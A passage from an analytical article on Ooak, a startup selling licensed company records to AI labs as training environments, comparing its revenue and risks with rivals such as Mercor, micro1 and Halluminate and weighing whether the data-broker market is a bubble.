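Data licensing is also growing quickly. 财联社 reported that Protege's deals for 2026 had reached at least $100 million by mid-August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. At its usual commission, Protege would have kept $25 million to $30 million of that. The deals cover more than office records, so the total doesn't show how much labs spend on office records alone.

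Figures from sales pitches need more caution. Mechanize, which sells tasks, published *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which argues that labs should pay well for tasks because each one uses about $2,400 of computing. The estimate assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt at $15 per million. Those 64 attempts cost $480, and the estimate assumes that the lab uses the task five times.

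A broken task wastes the computing used on it. If a lab's own cost were $3 per million tokens and it made 16 attempts, as in the Corecraft training, the same formula would put the cost of that waste at only $120. Longer office tasks would raise the cost again.

### Ooak and its rivals

Mercor is by far the most valuable of the rivals compared here. It raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Part of that money went to employees for their shares rather than to the company. Mercor started as an AI-driven hiring platform and later began supplying experts who produce training data. Its network now has more than five million people. It added simulated workplaces by buying Deeptune.

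micro1 is probably the most direct threat to Ooak. It plans to spend $1 billion over 12 months on buying and licensing company data, with capital from Citi and Hercules Capital, according to Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*. It advertises more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. At $500,000 each, $1 billion would pay for 2,000 licences, almost 30 times as many as Ooak has signed.

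Ooak's European base gives it some protection from competition. micro1 puts American companies first and accepts only English material, so a French manufacturer with French emails has fewer possible buyers. But the labs may also want less of that material, unless they are trying to improve their agents' work in French.

AfterQuery, founded in January 2025, passed a $100 million revenue run rate little more than a year later, according to Chowdhry's *AfterQuery*. It turns the knowledge of nearly 100,000 professionals into datasets and training environments. Investors valued it at $300 million, less than three times its run rate, which is low for a company growing so fast. They may have doubted that the revenue would last, or expected much of it to go to paying the professionals.

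Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, gives a firmer account of its revenue than Ooak does. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, bases the company's revenue run rate on a full quarter of delivered work that customers have paid for (Shao, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, 2026). Wu says four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers.

The figures below all date from 2026.

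| Company | Product | Revenue | Funding | Staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ooak | Offices rebuilt from licensed records | $100 million run rate | $3.7 million seed round | About 30 | 1 December, Shao |
| Mercor | Expert-made data, environments and company records | Not given | $750 million round | Not given | 10 November, Foody |
| micro1 | Environments built from company data | Not given | Financing for $1 billion of data purchases | Not given | 9 October, Constantin |
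| AfterQuery | Datasets and environments made with professionals | Over $100 million run rate | $30 million round | Not given | April, Chowdhry |
| Halluminate | Financial environments | Mid-eight-figure run rate | $38.5 million in total | 9 | 1 October, Shao |
| Plato | Jobs that professionals recreate as simulations | Not given | $19 million in total | Not given | 28 October, Stanciuc |
| Bespoke Labs | Simulated firms | Not given | $40 million in total | Not given | 7 July, Dina |

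Ooak's revenue works out to about $3.3 million per employee. Halluminate's is about $5.6 million if "mid-eight figures" means $50 million, so Ooak's claim is not unique in this market. But both companies supplied their own figures.

### If one lab stops buying

Suppose one lab accounts for half of Ooak's revenue in an $8.3 million month. If that lab stops buying and nothing else changes, monthly revenue falls to about $4.2 million and the annual run rate to $50 million. Ooak calculates its run rate from a two-month average, so its figure would still be $75 million after the first month without that lab.

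Ooak's costs might not fall as quickly as its revenue. It wants 100 employees by the end of 2027, who would cost $20 million a year, assuming $200,000 each, as before. If payments to suppliers and other direct costs took half of its revenue, Ooak would have $30 million a year left after salaries at a $100 million run rate, but only $5 million at a $50 million run rate. If direct costs took 70%, it would lose $5 million a year at a $50 million run rate.

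If the lab stayed but negotiated a 20% discount, Ooak would lose $10 million a year while its costs stayed the same.

Data companies have lost big customers before. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, Kourabi and Patel report, but several labs mostly stopped using it after its deal with Meta. They didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most. Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a data breach in spring 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

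These customers left over secrecy and security, so Ooak could lose customers for the same reasons even if its records were excellent. A breach could be especially harmful to Ooak because it holds other companies' private messages. If one lab bought Ooak, the other labs would probably stop buying from it, which makes Ooak less valuable to a lab as an acquisition.

Mercor's valuation doubled within months of losing Meta, but it also had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Ooak has claimed three frontier labs.

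### The case for a bubble

Shao reports that the growing number of AI data brokers has led to talk of a bubble. If it is a bubble, brokers are buying records, and investors are funding brokers, because they expect sales to AI labs that won't happen.

micro1's plan shows the scale of the bet. It intends to spend as much on company data in a year as Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on all training environments. The labs together can spend far more than Anthropic alone, and micro1 could sell the data over several years. But micro1 is only one of many sellers, and it has to earn back the cost of building the environments as well.

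Brokering looks easy to copy. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies in January, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. With Ooak, three people built the start of a $100 million business in a few months with almost no outside money, and others can probably try the same.

The number of startups doesn't show how many sell anything useful, though. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there were many "useless bad environments" because sellers used AI to copy websites and the copies were faulty. Other interviewees said quality was hard to maintain as production grew. Competitors that sell poor environments may therefore disappear without taking much business from Ooak.

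A few labs hold most of the power over prices. If Kourabi and Patel are right, Anthropic is encouraging new sellers partly to weaken all of them. Investors make this easier by covering sellers' losses while they compete for orders. Ooak says it makes a profit on every deal, so it would suffer if better-funded rivals sold below cost.

The labs may also need fewer examples as their models get better at applying old skills to new work. The experiments with Corecraft and other invented offices showed that training on one set of tasks can improve a model's performance on others. If an agent has learned purchasing from the records of five manufacturers, those of a sixth may add little. Ooak would then have to keep finding records of new kinds of work.

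Models still had much room to improve on some specialist work this summer. In August, Halluminate gave seven frontier models 88 tasks based on anonymized private-equity deals, and the best model averaged 51%. One task had an agent revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings while the terms kept changing. Models often left out required changes or relied on information that later messages had replaced. Halluminate sells environments aimed at such failures, so it benefits when models do badly on its tests. Newer models may also do much better.

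Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. If so, labs would have a reason to keep buying new environments, but sellers' existing ones would quickly lose value.

This is awkward for a company that sells real records, because the order for late seals will never be more complicated than it was in 2025. Ooak could combine it with hundreds of other orders and have an agent run the purchasing department for a month. But the longer the agent runs the department, the more its decisions will differ from the staff's, and the more the environment will have to simulate events that aren't in the records.

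Finally, the labs can make their own data. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A lab that builds its own environments doesn't pay a seller's profit margin and keeps its plans secret. It can also work directly with the companies whose software its agents use. OpenAI, for example, has partnered with Shopify and Stripe on shopping.

Software can already produce programming tasks in large numbers. Kourabi and Patel describe a project in which software sifted through 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub and kept 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Code suits this method because it often comes with tests that show whether a change works. Office records rarely come with such tests, so they would be harder for a lab to process automatically. Better models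 will probably make this easier for both Ooak and the labs.

The bubble argument is therefore more convincing about prices than about demand. Labs could keep buying office environments for years even as competition lowers prices and many brokers close.

### Vouteau's reply

Vouteau says much of Ooak's work, from extracting the records to connecting the files, begins after the supplier signs, which is a good answer to the claim that Ooak only introduces sellers to buyers. He told Butcher that Ooak wants to stand out by "owning the entire data value chain".

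The difficulty of preparing company records doesn't necessarily keep rivals out. Like Ooak, micro1 removes personal information, lets suppliers review samples and turns the records into training environments. Mercor bought much of the expertise it lacked when it acquired Deeptune. Ooak's best defence would be to make fewer errors than its rivals, but it has published no error rates that a buyer could compare.

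He also argues that the leading models now perform about equally well, so training data will determine which labs pull ahead. But on OfficeTown's simulated office tasks, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Better training data, more computing power or better training methods might explain that gap.

Kourabi and Patel describe a case that partly supports him. For 18 months, they write, OpenAI built its main models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them through further training. That training needed good tasks. But OpenAI was also greatly increasing the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much the tasks contributed.

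Anthropic also expects computing power and AI-led research to matter a great deal. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing as a plan centred on using AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic says in it that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If AI systems find better training methods, a lab could get more from the data it already has.

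Spending alone doesn't show which input matters most, because data might be both essential and cheap. Mechanize reasonably argues that a lab needs both computing and good tasks, and that a severe shortage of one wastes money spent on the other.

Ooak's records can give some labs an advantage only if other labs don't have them. If Ooak sells the same dataset to three labs, it may improve all three labs' models without changing how they rank. Kourabi and Patel believe that access to training environments played a huge part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They also think that Surge AI was selling to the developers of both. If so, a shared supplier may have helped trailing labs catch up. Vouteau's argument therefore mainly supports exclusive sales.

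He also predicts that demand will spread as training gets easier and more companies want their own models. Foody predicts the same, and says that large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies are adopting the services Mercor built for frontier labs. Mercor sells those services, and Foody doesn't say how much these customers spend.

Some companies outside the big labs train models. Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, trained competitive models with the help of data from their users, according to Kourabi and Patel. Salesforce has built a model called Koa. The analyst Keith Kirkpatrick argues, in a piece listed in Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, that Koa's real advantage is Salesforce's own data on customer relationships.

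These examples support Vouteau's view of demand for training, but not his view of demand for Ooak's library. A company that wants an agent to follow its own procedures will mostly need its own records. It could pay Ooak to turn those into a private training environment, and Vouteau told Butcher that he expects businesses to keep improving their AI systems with their own data. This work could bring Ooak steadier revenue than one-off extracts, and the customer wouldn't have to sell its records. But it is a different business, and Ooak would have to find and serve many smaller customers. Halluminate has decided to concentrate on the labs for now.

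### Signs to watch for

Repeat orders would be the best evidence of lasting demand. A lab that bought records, trained a model on them and then ordered more probably found them useful. A second order for the same kind of work would be stronger evidence than an order in a new field, which might only be another trial. Ooak could publish the share of its revenue that comes from repeat customers without naming them.

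Prices per task would show whether competition is weakening the sellers. The range of $200 to $2,000 from early 2026 is a useful baseline, but only for tasks of similar difficulty. If tasks become twice as complex and the price stays at $1,000, sellers are doing more work for the same money. A fall in price wouldn't hurt Ooak much if its own costs fell faster.

Vouteau's prediction of broader demand would be much more plausible if sales outside the largest labs grew as a share of revenue, though a few small trials wouldn't be enough. If Ooak's biggest customer provided half of its revenue today and a quarter in a year, with total revenue still rising, losing that lab would be far less dangerous.

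The labs' hiring could show whether they plan to keep buying before sellers' revenue does. A lab that hires people to license company records or build simulated offices may be preparing to replace Ooak, while one that hires people to manage outside vendors probably plans to keep buying. In January, OpenAI was building its in-house data team and Anthropic had built a platform for working with vendors. But less hiring inside a lab won't always help brokers. xAI, now SpaceXAI, paused hiring for its in-house tutor team in June, and by September SpaceX was discussing buying failed startups' records itself.
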